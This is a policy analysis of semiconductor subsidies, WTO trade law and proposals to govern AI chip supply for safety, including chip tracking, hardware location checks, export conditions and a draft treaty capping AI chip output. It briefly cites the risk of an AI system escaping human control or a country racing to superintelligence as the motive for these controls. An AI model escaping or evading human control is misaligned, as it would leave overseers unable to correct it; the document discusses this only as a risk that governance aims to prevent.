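*Semiconductors Minilateral Agreement*, published in the *Journal of World Trade*, gives more attention to disputes between allies. A "minilateral" agreement is one among a small group of states, here like-minded ones. The article focuses on "friendly fire", when one country's sanctions or export controls harm companies in a friendly country. It proposes a permanent forum with common rules and standards, shared monitoring and joint planning for shortages. Governments would also use the forum to cooperate on subsidies and export controls.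 It would serve some of the same functions as GAMS, but without China. It could have helped with the Solidigm dispute, in which American licensing rules reportedly ended an investment that American officials wanted.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to make technology supply chains less dependent on unreliable suppliers. VOA (2026) reports that the United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. On 15 November 2026 those six signed the San Francisco Declaration with India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, but the EU and Taiwan did not sign.

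The declaration is about the supply chains behind "super intelligence" (SI). Current US government documents use this term for artificial intelligence in general, not only for a future system that exceeds human abilities. A footnote says that for some participants the term refers to "artificial intelligence".

The full text, as reproduced by Tulsa Today, does not contain the word "subsidy". The closest passage is in the preamble, where the participants stress the importance of coordinated efforts against "non-market policies and practices" and their effects on markets. They also want to protect private investment and ensure a level playing field. None of this obliges a member to report, limit or withdraw a subsidy.

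The operative part defines sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and declares that protecting them is a shared task. The proposed working groups cover:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the AI supply chain
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

Members could discuss subsidies in the supply chain group, but the declaration doesn't call for it. Several members subsidise chip plants, so they have good reason not to raise the subject.

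China's foreign ministry objected to the group rather than to any particular commitment. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said AI should benefit all of humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it had said the aim was not to isolate any country.

Neither Pax Silica nor the October platforms limit subsidies for AI chips. The platforms cover foundational chips. Pax Silica covers the AI supply chain, but its members have promised to protect that supply chain, not to limit their spending on it.

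## What proposals would govern chip and compute supply for the sake of AI safety?

The most advanced AI systems need many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few plants can make. Governments that control those plants could supply chips only to buyers that follow safety rules. Several proposals since 2023 build on this idea and aim to prevent catastrophes, such as terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon or an AI system escaping human control.

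AI chips are usually compared to nuclear materials, but in one respect they are easier to control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use item covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59. The most advanced AI chips are also only about one in 400,000 chips, so rules for them could leave most of the industry unaffected. And they go out of date within a few years, so a country can't rely on a stockpile for long.

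*The Closing Window* (2026) calls the concentrated chip supply chain a governance asset, because inspectors would have fewer plants to monitor, and recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep it concentrated. Fab subsidies can erode this advantage. Governments that subsidise fabs as insurance against a blockade of Taiwan want more plants in more places. The two aims conflict less if the new plants are in countries that would accept inspection, and *The Closing Window* would allow equipment exports to such countries.

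### Security duties in the CHIPS Act

The United States already attaches security conditions to chip subsidies. For ten years after receiving a CHIPS Act award, a company may not substantially expand its chipmaking in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this rules out most new fabs there, as well as extensions that raise an existing plant's capacity by more than 5% over the ten years. The limit is 10% for plants making older chips, and a company may build a new plant for such chips if they mainly serve the local market.

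The Act also bans joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign organisations, such as companies in which one of the four governments holds at least 25%, on technologies that raise security concerns. The ban can cover work that an export licence would allow. A company that breaks this rule has to repay its whole award, while a company that breaks the expansion rule may have to do so.

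These duties were easier to pass than a law binding every company. A bill to screen American investment in China failed because business opposed it, according to *CHIPS China Guardrails* (Ebrahimi 2023). The CHIPS Act limits apply only to companies that want the money, and each can decide whether the grant is worth more than expanding in China. TSMC and South Korea's chip industry association asked the Commerce Department to limit its ban on joint research to organisations already on American export blacklists. The department refused but exempted patent licences, technical standards work and repairs to equipment that companies had sold. As of October 2023, no other chip-producing country had tied subsidies to security duties in this way.

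Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American securities regulator, shows that the limits on foreign expansion and joint research also survived a renegotiation. When the US government exchanged Intel's unpaid grants for shares in August 2025, it dropped the project milestones, most workforce requirements and Intel's duty to share excess profits. It agreed to release Intel from its obligations as far as the law allowed, but the limits on expansion and research are in the CHIPS Act itself. A safety condition would therefore probably last longer in a subsidy law than in a contract with one company.

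The CHIPS Act duties are meant to slow China's chip industry and do little for AI safety directly. A subsidised fab in Arizona can make AI chips for any customer that export rules allow, whatever that customer plans to train.

### What could a government require of a subsidised fab?

A safety condition could use the same legal method. For our $3 billion grant, the government might require the company to:

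- give every AI chip an identity number and report who buys it
- let inspectors check the number of chips shipped against the number of wafers processed
- refuse to make AI chips without agreed security features
- repay the grant if it breaks these terms

The duty to include security features is the most awkward of these, because contract manufacturers such as TSMC don't design the chips they make. They could still refuse orders for chips that lack the features. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that fabs know a lot about their customers' designs, and that every customer needs a design kit specific to the fab. But if the duty covered only the subsidised plant, a reluctant customer could move its order to another of the company's plants. The duty would have to cover all of them, much as the CHIPS Act limits what a company with a grant for an American fab may build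 in China.

A grant may be too small to persuade a chipmaker to accept safety duties. If those duties cost TSMC 1% of its 2024 sales each year, the ten-year total would be about $9 billion, more than its $6.6 billion grant. The American tax credit would give the government more leverage. At 35%, the credit on TSMC's planned $65 billion investment could be worth about $23 billion, if all of the spending qualified.

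The conditions on a subsidy, however generous, wouldn't bind a company that turned it down or a Chinese chipmaker that was never eligible. A government can reach more companies by making those conditions a legal requirement for all chip manufacturers. *The Closing Window* suggests such a requirement as one way to get monitoring technology into chips. A government that tried this would face the kind of opposition that defeated the investment bill.

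### Export access in return for security features

Chip designers would do much of the work on security features, and CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes rewarding them without spending public money, through "advance export market commitments". The Commerce Department would promise chip companies access to foreign markets if they built specified security features into their products.

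The term adapts "advance market commitments", in which a government guarantees a market for a product, such as a vaccine, before anyone has developed it. Under the CNAS plan, the government might promise to approve more sales to lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend export controls to more countries, but it wouldn't promise to buy any chips.

One proposed feature is a security module that stops an AI chip from working unless its software is up to date and, where the rules require one, it has a current licence. A simpler feature checks the chip's location by having a trusted server send it a signal and time the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites an estimate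 that a software-only version of this check would cost less than $1 million to develop.

In that paper's example of how export licences could work, the United States would normally approve sales to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates if the chips could verify their location, and normally refuse them if they couldn't. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly proposes tighter controls on chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse, but not on more secure ones. CNAS also wants the government to pay for some of the research, through bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That would be a new subsidy, though small compared with the cost of a fab.

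The features need not take up much of the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design with 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

The main objection is that an owner with physical access to a chip can tamper with it. CNAS accepts that companies didn't design today's security features to withstand a well-funded attacker, and estimates that better ones would take 18 months to four years to develop. Ansari allows another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are the least developed of the 20 in Ansari's review.

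Ansari replies that chips don't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves a visible trace that occasional inspections can detect, much as nuclear inspectors use seals. This is a good answer for countries that admit inspectors, but it helps less with smuggled chips, whose owners won't admit them.

### Chips for countries that regulate AI

A government could also make access to chips depend on how the buyer's country regulates AI. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, borrows the name and some of the logic from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. The United States and its allies would form the core of a group whose members made three commitments:

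- to regulate the most advanced AI systems within their borders
- to share the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer countries
- to stop non-members from undercutting these rules, for example by restricting exports of AI chips and cloud computing

Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would assess each other. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to AI chips and software.

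Benefit-sharing would probably require new subsidies. O'Keefe's examples include cheap access to AI models, reserved computing capacity and cash. These benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation and give them a reason to join. However, a country might collect chips or AI models and then leave. Rented computing power would be safer to offer than chips because the provider could cut it off.

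Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards and check that governments enforced them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, chip-producing countries would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly makes nuclear exports conditional on the buyer's compliance with International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards.

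Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases:

1. Every advanced AI chip gets a unique identity number, and a registry records each transfer. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. The last recorded holder is responsible if a chip goes missing, and auditors make random checks.
3. New chips must have security features, such as location checks or limits on how many chips a user can connect.
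4. Members stop selling large quantities to countries outside the International AI Agency.

Random checks work because training an advanced model takes so many chips. If a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly passed on 1,000 of them, an auditor who looks for 300 randomly chosen chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300).

The first three phases would benefit ordinary export controls even if governments never agreed on safety rules. This makes the plan easier to start, but it also means governments could build the whole tracking system and stop before phase four.

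Belfield admits that withholding chips would encourage countries to smuggle them, find ways to train AI with fewer of them, or make their own. He replied in 2024 that American export controls already created these incentives, that smuggling was fairly small, and that an independent supply chain was years if not decades away. His claim about smuggling is hard to check. CNAS describes one reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, put 2,400 AI chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

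Belfield also expected the export controls to last because both American parties supported them, and he thought his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to advanced chips. But President Trump has now agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, so the United States can hardly offer access to them as a reward for regulating AI.

China's own supply chain is the more lasting problem. O'Keefe lists it among the open questions, since a country that can make enough AI chips has little to fear from expulsion. Withholding chips may give China a stronger reason to subsidise its fabs. This could intensify the subsidy race, and each new Chinese AI-chip fab would weaken a plan that relies on access to chips.

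Some large importers might object too. Belfield mentions Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which could resent a system that divides countries into those that may have advanced chips and those that may not. The necessary exporters also do not all belong to an existing group. Pax Silica, for example, does not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based.

### A cap on AI chip production

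Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental tasks, until it is safe to do so (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The United States and China would lead the agreement together.

The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility.

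Under Article VI, inspectors would track AI chips and their memory from fabrication through packaging and testing to the data centre. A plant whose output they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. Countries in the agreement could normally buy AI chips from each other, while countries outside it normally couldn't buy them at all.

The rules would be stricter for machines that make AI chips. Even a sale between members would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Scher and colleagues explain that a fab can produce chips for many years, while an AI chip is useful for only a few. They worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

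This rule could limit subsidised fabs without mentioning subsidies. Japan could pay for a new plant, but either the United States or China could stop it from getting the machines. How often that happens would depend on an annex that nobody has written. The draft lets members trade freely in equipment for other advanced chips, but the same lithography machine can print a phone processor or an AI processor.

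Paragraph 7 of Article VI lets the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap would allow members to replace old chips and expand a little for approved uses. Its purpose is to prevent "breakout", in which a country leaves the agreement and builds superintelligence before others can stop it.

A cap on AI chips would need to limit their total performance rather than their number, or governments would also have to stop chips from improving. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips and replaces 4 million of them each year. If each new chip is twice as powerful as the one it replaces, total computing power grows by 20% in a year although the number of chips stays the same. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes how inspectors could check for improvements by monitoring design software and the leading fabs or by taking finished chips apart.

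A cap on AI chip output would also leave most of the fabs in place, because AI chips have so far used only a small share of leading-edge processor wafers. A country that left the agreement could switch a large phone-chip fab to AI processors. It would have more trouble getting high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so limits on memory and packaging plants would probably do more to prevent such a breakout than a limit on processors.

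The draft doesn't specify which countries' plants would have to produce less. If the cap allowed 5 million chips and existing plants could make 10 million, governments would have to divide the quota among Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, China and others. Subsidizing extra AI-chip capacity would then make little commercial sense, unless more capacity helped a country claim a bigger quota.

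Treaties have allowed factory inspections before. A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of certain factories for 13 years and X-ray some of the vehicles that left. A chip's purpose is harder to see from the outside than a missile's, but Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise current AI chips by their large memory and specialised circuits. Taiwan, which most countries don't recognise as a state, already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and it could accept chip inspections in the same way.

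### If AI needs fewer chips

All of these plans become less effective if developers learn to train dangerous AI with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 calculations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s need about two years to do 10^24 calculations and about a week to do 10^22. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, the same hundredfold drop would take about two and a half years.

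Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as chips. Their draft would ban work on more efficient training methods, and inspectors would interview researchers and check that approved training runs used only permitted techniques. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because a limit on chips alone would eventually have to cover home computers.

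They are probably right that chip limits can't hold for decades without research limits. But the research ban would be much harder to enforce than a rule about fabs, since a new algorithm can fit in a short document. The less ambitious plans have no research ban. O'Keefe and Belfield's plan could lower the threshold for controls as AI became more efficient, but the controls would then affect more and more ordinary customers. CNAS makes the same criticism of export controls.

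This draft would leave a smaller gap around China's chip industry than a plan limited to American allies, because inspectors would monitor Chinese fabs too. In return, China would get a veto over sales of chipmaking machines to other members. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence in 2025 to accept such a deal.

### Tracking chips from the fab

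Nearly every plan includes chip tracking, because an inspector can't check what a chip is doing without knowing where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. Several small data centres can increasingly work together on one training run, and each would be hard to find. The few plants that make AI chips are much easier to monitor.

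*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production and three would inspect fabs, but only two would cap production. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips from the fab should be feasible and would still work if a violation came to require less computing. In the worst case, governments could halt production, because so few plants are involved.

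Finding the chips that companies have already sold would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, for which researchers had reached these results:

| What researchers know | Chips |
|---|---|
| Which company owns them | 15.7 million |
| Only that they are in the group attributed to China | 1.1 million |
| Owners are smaller companies or unknown | 3.4 million |

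Epoch AI identified data centres housing about 15% of all the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even 100,000 chips would make 6,250 clusters of 16.

Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s. The limit in Scher and colleagues' draft is 16 chips, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, tips from employees and searches to find clusters between those sizes.

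The strongest argument for tracking chips early is that every untracked chip sold before an agreement adds to the stock that inspectors must later find, though old chips will matter less as they wear out or become obsolete. A registry also commits governments to little, since they can record where chips go without deciding how anyone may use them.

A plant that can make advanced AI chips is too large and complex to hide, so secret fabs are not yet a serious concern. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to change if much simpler chips are enough for dangerous AI, but by then hidden data centres would already be the bigger problem.

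### Do any of these proposals limit subsidies?

None of these proposals directly limits what a government may pay a chipmaker.

| Proposal | What it regulates | Likely effect on subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act duties | Recipients' expansion and research | Adds conditions, doesn't limit the amount |
| CNAS export commitments | Access to foreign markets | Replaces some payments with market access |
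| Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement | Which countries can buy AI chips | May encourage excluded countries to subsidise fabs |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | AI chip output and sales of equipment | Makes some fab subsidies pointless |
| Chip tracking | Where AI chips go | Little direct effect |

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison suggests the same thing, since its categories of measures include export controls and production caps but not subsidies. However, they looked only at technical enforcement, so a proposal for subsidy rules could easily fall outside their study.

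Under a fairly simple combined rule, governments would agree to subsidise an AI-chip fab only if its owner joined the tracking system, and to tell each other the size of the grant and the planned capacity. Inspectors would learn about new plants years before those plants produced chips. Competitors would get the figures they need to judge the subsidy, figures that neither the WTO nor GAMS reliably provides.

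A chip registry could also help customs officers apply duties on subsidised chips, which have been weakened by the difficulty of identifying who made the chips inside imported products. The registry would show who made the AI chips in an imported server. But chipmakers may cooperate less with safety inspectors if the same records could lead to a duty on their products. Governments might have to keep some tracking data out of trade cases to get chipmakers to share it.

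## Would a chip agreement made for safety fit trade law, and would states keep it?

Governments could combine the reporting, inspection and supply rules from these proposals in one agreement. Take a model agreement with four clauses:

1. Members tell each other the size and terms of every fab subsidy.
2. They subsidise an AI-chip fab only if inspectors may count what it makes.
3. They don't sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.
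4. Together they make no more than an agreed quantity of AI chips each year.

No government has proposed this package. The last two clauses are close to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

### Reporting and inspection

The reporting clause raises no legal problem. Article 25 of the SCM Agreement already requires members to report subsidies, and governments are free to tell each other more.

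The inspection clause is a subsidy condition, but it is not one of the two that the SCM Agreement prohibits. A government would violate that prohibition only if it also made the fab buy its tracking equipment from a domestic supplier.

Inspection wouldn't protect the subsidy from other complaints. If our $3 billion fab admitted inspectors but took sales from a Malaysian chipmaker, Malaysia could still claim serious prejudice or impose a countervailing duty. Members of the chip agreement could promise not to take these steps against each other, but the promise wouldn't bind other countries.

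### Refusing to sell to outsiders

The third clause conflicts with three articles of the GATT. Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, covers exports as well as imports. Article XI forbids export bans, and Article XIII requires a country that restricts exports to one member to restrict them to all. If members sold chips to Japan but not to Brazil, they would break all three unless an exception applied.

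Article XX(b) excuses measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". This defence might be available despite disagreement about the risks of AI. In a 2001 case about France's asbestos ban, the Appellate Body held that a government may rely on a respected minority opinion among scientists. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

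A bigger problem could be that the model agreement doesn't stop members from training dangerous AI themselves. A panel could reasonably doubt that refusing chips to Brazil protects anyone if American developers face no limits on how they use theirs. In 2011 a panel rejected China's argument that its export limits on some raw materials protected health, because China couldn't show that the limits would reduce pollution.

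Article XX also doesn't excuse arbitrary discrimination between countries in the same position. In 2007 the Appellate Body accepted that Brazil's import ban on retreaded tyres could be necessary for health, because mosquitoes breed in old tyres. Brazil lost anyway because it had exempted its partners in Mercosur, a trade bloc, for reasons unrelated to health. A chip agreement could fail in the same way if members refused chips to a country that regulated AI strictly and admitted inspectors but hadn't signed. It would be legally safer to base access to chips on how a country behaves, whether or not it has signed.

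A complainant could also propose a less restrictive measure, such as renting computing power to outsiders in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow such rentals at first, which would make its ban on chip sales easier to defend.

The security exception suits a permanent ban less well, because panels look for an emergency and the military-supply clause requires a military purpose. The exception's clause on UN duties would allow a ban if the Security Council ordered countries not to supply AI chips to certain buyers, but any of the five permanent members could veto the order.

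### Capping output

A cap on a plant's total chip output, wherever it sells the chips, might be legal because Article XI doesn't cover limits on production. No panel has ruled on the closest parallel, the production quotas of oil-exporting countries.

Most of the AI chips made in Taiwan go abroad, so a cap on Taiwan's output would in practice limit its exports. A trade panel that followed the 1988 ruling on Japanese chip prices could find that the cap breaches trade law. A member that cut its exports while fully supplying its own data centres would almost certainly lose such a case.

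### The waiver for conflict diamonds

WTO members can waive a rule, and they have done so for the Kimberley Process's ban on trading rough diamonds with non-participants. The process certifies rough diamonds to keep those that finance rebel movements off the market.

The WTO waiver of May 2003 suspended Articles I, XI and XIII for these bans on diamond trade (White House, *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act*, 2003). A ban on chip sales would break the same articles. Any WTO member could opt in to the waiver by notifying the organisation. The American law on conflict diamonds applied only while either the waiver or a binding Security Council decision was in effect.

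Waivers are temporary. The diamond waiver first ran to the end of 2006, and a later extension ran to the end of 2024. Another request was up for decision that December, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024). The EU's notification of its diamond controls, WTO's *European Union #229 (v.4)* (2024), still cited the waiver after a revision in February 2025. WTO rules allow three-quarters of members to grant a waiver, but in practice members decide by consensus, so China could block a waiver for a chip agreement aimed at it.

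The Kimberley Process has 60 participants representing 86 countries, and all of them submitted the required trade statistics for 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026). Fewer than half of WTO members submitted their subsidy reports for the same year. One likely reason is that countries outside the Kimberley Process can't trade rough diamonds with those inside it, while a WTO member that fails to report its subsidies loses almost nothing. A complete set of reports may still contain false figures.

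The UN General Assembly and the Security Council have both called the Kimberley Process a valuable contribution to breaking the link between diamonds and armed conflict. But participants have been unable to update its definition of a conflict diamond, which covers only those that rebels use, because every participant has to agree to a change. In November 2025 six of them blocked a wider definition, according to an association of African producers quoted in Rapaport's *African Group Names Countries That Blocked New Conflict-Diamond Definition*. The association included the EU among the six, although EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025) says the EU had wanted a "meaningful expansion". The next attempt ended without agreement on 4 December 2026 (IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*).

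Such a rule would be worse for chips than for diamonds, because the definition of an AI chip would need updating every year or two, while that of a diamond doesn't change.

### Ozone and trade with non-parties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Unlike the Kimberley Process, it limits what its own members produce and use. It also restricts their trade with non-parties. The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* gave members a year to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. Bans on products containing the chemicals were to follow. Developing-country members could not export the chemicals to non-parties from 1993. UNEP's amended version extends the import ban to more groups of chemicals.

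*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) gives two reasons for rules of this kind: they encourage countries to join, and they keep outsiders from enjoying the benefits without making similar efforts.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators considered the GATT before they finished the text. According to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), their trade experts provisionally concluded that the Protocol's trade measures could be compatible with the GATT if they were clearly not arbitrary or unjustifiable. No government has challenged those measures at the GATT or the WTO. The Protocol also lets members exempt a non-party that follows its rules. A similar exemption in a chip agreement could cover Taiwan.

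Brack concluded in a 1996 study that these provisions had helped significantly to attract signatories and limit ozone depletion, though illegal trade had become a problem. Every UN member state has since joined.

Reporting was patchy at first, but questioning members helped. By the mid-1990s the Protocol's compliance committee had summoned 16 members that persistently failed to submit data. Four didn't cooperate, and about half of the other 12 produced some figures at the meeting or shortly before it.

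The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent, but its members gave up much less than members of a chip agreement would have to. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned gases, so countries could switch without losing refrigeration. Advanced AI chips have no substitute yet, and governments expect them to matter more each year.

### Subsidy rules for fishing

The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies comes closest to the inspection clause because it limits subsidies for a purpose other than trade. Mongabay reports that governments spend an estimated $35 billion a year on fishing subsidies, and that a 2019 study classed more than $22 billion of this as harmful. In 2022, after 21 years of talks, WTO members split the subject in two and agreed on the easier half. That agreement entered into force on 15 September 2025.

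Tipping and Irschlinger (2026), in *Examining Key Steps in "Fish 2" negotiations*, list the three situations in which this first part bans subsidies:

- illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing
- fishing an overfished stock that nobody is managing
- fishing on the high seas outside any management arrangement

The WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies bans certain subsidies, including those for fishing overfished stocks, without requiring proof that they took sales from another country. A chip agreement could similarly ban subsidies to any AI-chip fab that inspectors can't enter. Whether inspectors can enter a fab is also easier to check than whether a fish stock is overfished.

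By the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, 116 of the 166 WTO members had ratified the first part. India followed in the summer, but Indonesia still hasn't (SeafoodSource, *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies*). The agreement's committee held its first regular meeting on 1 May 2026 (World Trade Scanner, *WTO Fisheries Subsidy Panel Holds First Meet*, 2026), so there has been little time for results.

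The second part would cover subsidies that make fleets too large. The latest draft lists eight types, including help with vessels and fuel, and treats them as harmful unless the government shows it keeps fish stocks sustainable. The draft exempts members with less than 0.8% of the world's catch. Negotiators also considered a cap on each member's total subsidies but had dropped it by 2022.

The United States, India and Indonesia oppose the draft. The United States rejects preferential treatment for developing countries, India wants a 25-year transition for them, and Indonesia says the draft threatens its control of its own waters. If members don't agree on a second part by September 2029, the first part ends unless they decide otherwise (IISD's *Fisheries Subsidies at a Crossroads*). That clause was meant to press governments to finish, but it also lets a few of them end rules that most members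 have ratified.

China supports the fisheries deal. Xuefei Shi, a researcher quoted by SeafoodSource, says China could cut support for its shrinking domestic fleet and leave support for its distant-water fleet unchanged. A chip agreement with one limit for all subsidies would similarly let a government cut its grants for foundational chips and keep paying for AI-chip fabs.

### Three aims that conflict

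A government that wants efficiency should prefer fewer subsidies and large plants wherever production is cheapest. If it wants secure supply, it should prefer plants in more countries, including its own. Inspectors would want as few sites as possible. Scher and colleagues say that probably only two or three plants have the type of production line that makes most AI processors. Scher and Thiergart add that concentrating computing power means fewer governments have to cooperate.

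Suppose the world's AI chips come from 10 sites (three processor fabs, four memory plants and three packaging plants) and no country has all three types. Five governments then each subsidise one plant of each type, at $3 billion a plant. Alternatively, they could share two such sets of backup plants. (The numbers are invented.)

| | No new plants | Five national sets | Two shared sets |
|---|---|---|---|
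| Cost of grants | None | $45 billion | $18 billion |
| Sites to inspect | 10 | 25 | 16 |
| Inspectors, at 12 a site | 120 | 300 | 192 |
| Chance that a site is among 10 visited in a month | 100% | 40% | 63% |
| Countries with all three types of plant | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Inspectors also have to follow chips between plants. If every processor and memory plant may supply every packaging plant, the original 10 sites have 21 possible routes and the 25 sites have 136. If the plants in each new set supply only each other, the 25 sites have 31 routes. Self-sufficient national industries are therefore easier to monitor than the same number of plants trading freely, although they are the least efficient arrangement.

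The extra inspectors would be affordable. Nuclear inspectors already monitor more than 700 facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. At $250,000 a person each year, a team of 12 would cost $30 million over ten years, or 1% of a $3 billion grant.

The last row of the table is more worrying because a country with all three types of plant could leave the agreement and keep making AI chips, at least until it needed new machines or spare parts. Members would also lose their best way to punish a cheat, which is to withhold the parts it can't make. Sharing backup plants reduces this danger, but each government then has to trust its partner to deliver in a crisis.

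### What a cap does to prices

Suppose members would otherwise make 10 million AI chips a year, at a cost of $10,000 each, and sell them for $30,000. They agree to make only 8 million. If buyers still spend $300 billion in total, the price rises to $37,500. Members' chipmakers earn $220 billion instead of $200 billion, although they make fewer chips. (The price would rise less if buyers cut their spending.)

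A newcomer outside the agreement whose chips cost $32,000 each to make would lose $2,000 on every chip at the old price. If it adds 500,000 chips to the capped market, it reverses a quarter of the cut in world output and the price falls to about $35,300. It still makes a profit of $3,300 a chip, or about $1.6 billion a year.

The ban on sales to outsiders makes this worse, because countries that can't buy from members become the newcomer's customers. Members could refuse to buy the newcomer's chips, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with chemicals, and deny it chipmaking machines. Denying it machines would work better, since the most advanced ones come only from ASML. Without control of those machines, a cap would make it profitable for outsiders to build the fabs that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

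### Objections and replies

A cap that raises chipmakers' profits looks like a cartel. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida paid more than $700 million in American fines for running an illegal cartel that fixed memory chip prices around 2000. Governments could answer part of this objection by setting the cap themselves and auctioning permits. If each permit sold for the $7,500 price increase, 8 million permits would raise $60 billion a year. Buyers would still pay the increase, but the money would go to the public instead of the chipmakers. Free permits might also count as subsidies, a question lawyers already debate about free emission permits.

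Countries outside the agreement could call it disguised protection and cite American officials, who have openly described chip policy as part of a contest with China. A panel could test the agreement's stated purpose against that record, as in the clean-energy case. Members would have a fairly good defense if they limited their own most dangerous AI work and supplied chips to any country that accepted the same limits. Without such limits, I expect the complaint would succeed and would deserve to.

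Poorer countries would pay more for chips under rules they hadn't written. India makes a related argument about fishing, reporting that it spends $35 a year per fisher while some rich countries spend up to $79,000. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members added a fund to help them pay. A chip agreement could fund similar help with auction revenue. At $2 an hour per chip, 5% of the $60 billion would rent about 170,000 AI chips for a year. Rented chips would also stay in monitored data centres. But renting is a poor substitute for owning the hardware because the provider can cut off access, and governments that already worry about depending on foreign clouds are unlikely to be satisfied with it.

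Weak enforcement is a harder objection to answer. The United States could still block any WTO ruling against it. Under the agreement itself, members could stop supplying a small country that cheated, but they could hardly do this to the United States, the main buyer, or to Taiwan, the main producer.

### Which clauses could last?

Reporting has the best chance because it is legal and cheap, and governments could start without a decision by the whole WTO. They should make a benefit depend on it, as the Kimberley Process does, perhaps by promising not to challenge subsidies that a member has fully reported.

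The inspection clause could probably last too, because a company that wants billions of dollars has a reason to admit inspectors. It is harder to persuade governments to refuse money to a company that keeps inspectors out. A government that thinks its rivals are cheating will be tempted to fund the fab anyway, so at least the main AI-chip-producing countries need to join from the start.

A ban on sales to outsiders is less likely to last in the form proposed here. It might survive as a rule that denies chips to buyers who refuse inspection, whether or not their country has signed the agreement. Signatories could add such a rule to their existing export controls while they sought a waiver. They would have trouble making it part of WTO law, because every WTO member must consent before an agreement is added to the WTO's treaties, even if it binds only its signatories. Agreements on investment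 and electronic commerce were waiting for that consent in December 2024, according to Global Affairs Canada's agenda.

The output cap is the least likely to survive. It has the most uncertain legal basis, and members would have to divide a valuable quota. The better the cap worked, the more an outsider could earn by ignoring it. Governments might accept a cap if they came to fear superintelligence as much as Scher and colleagues do, but trade law would then probably not stop them.
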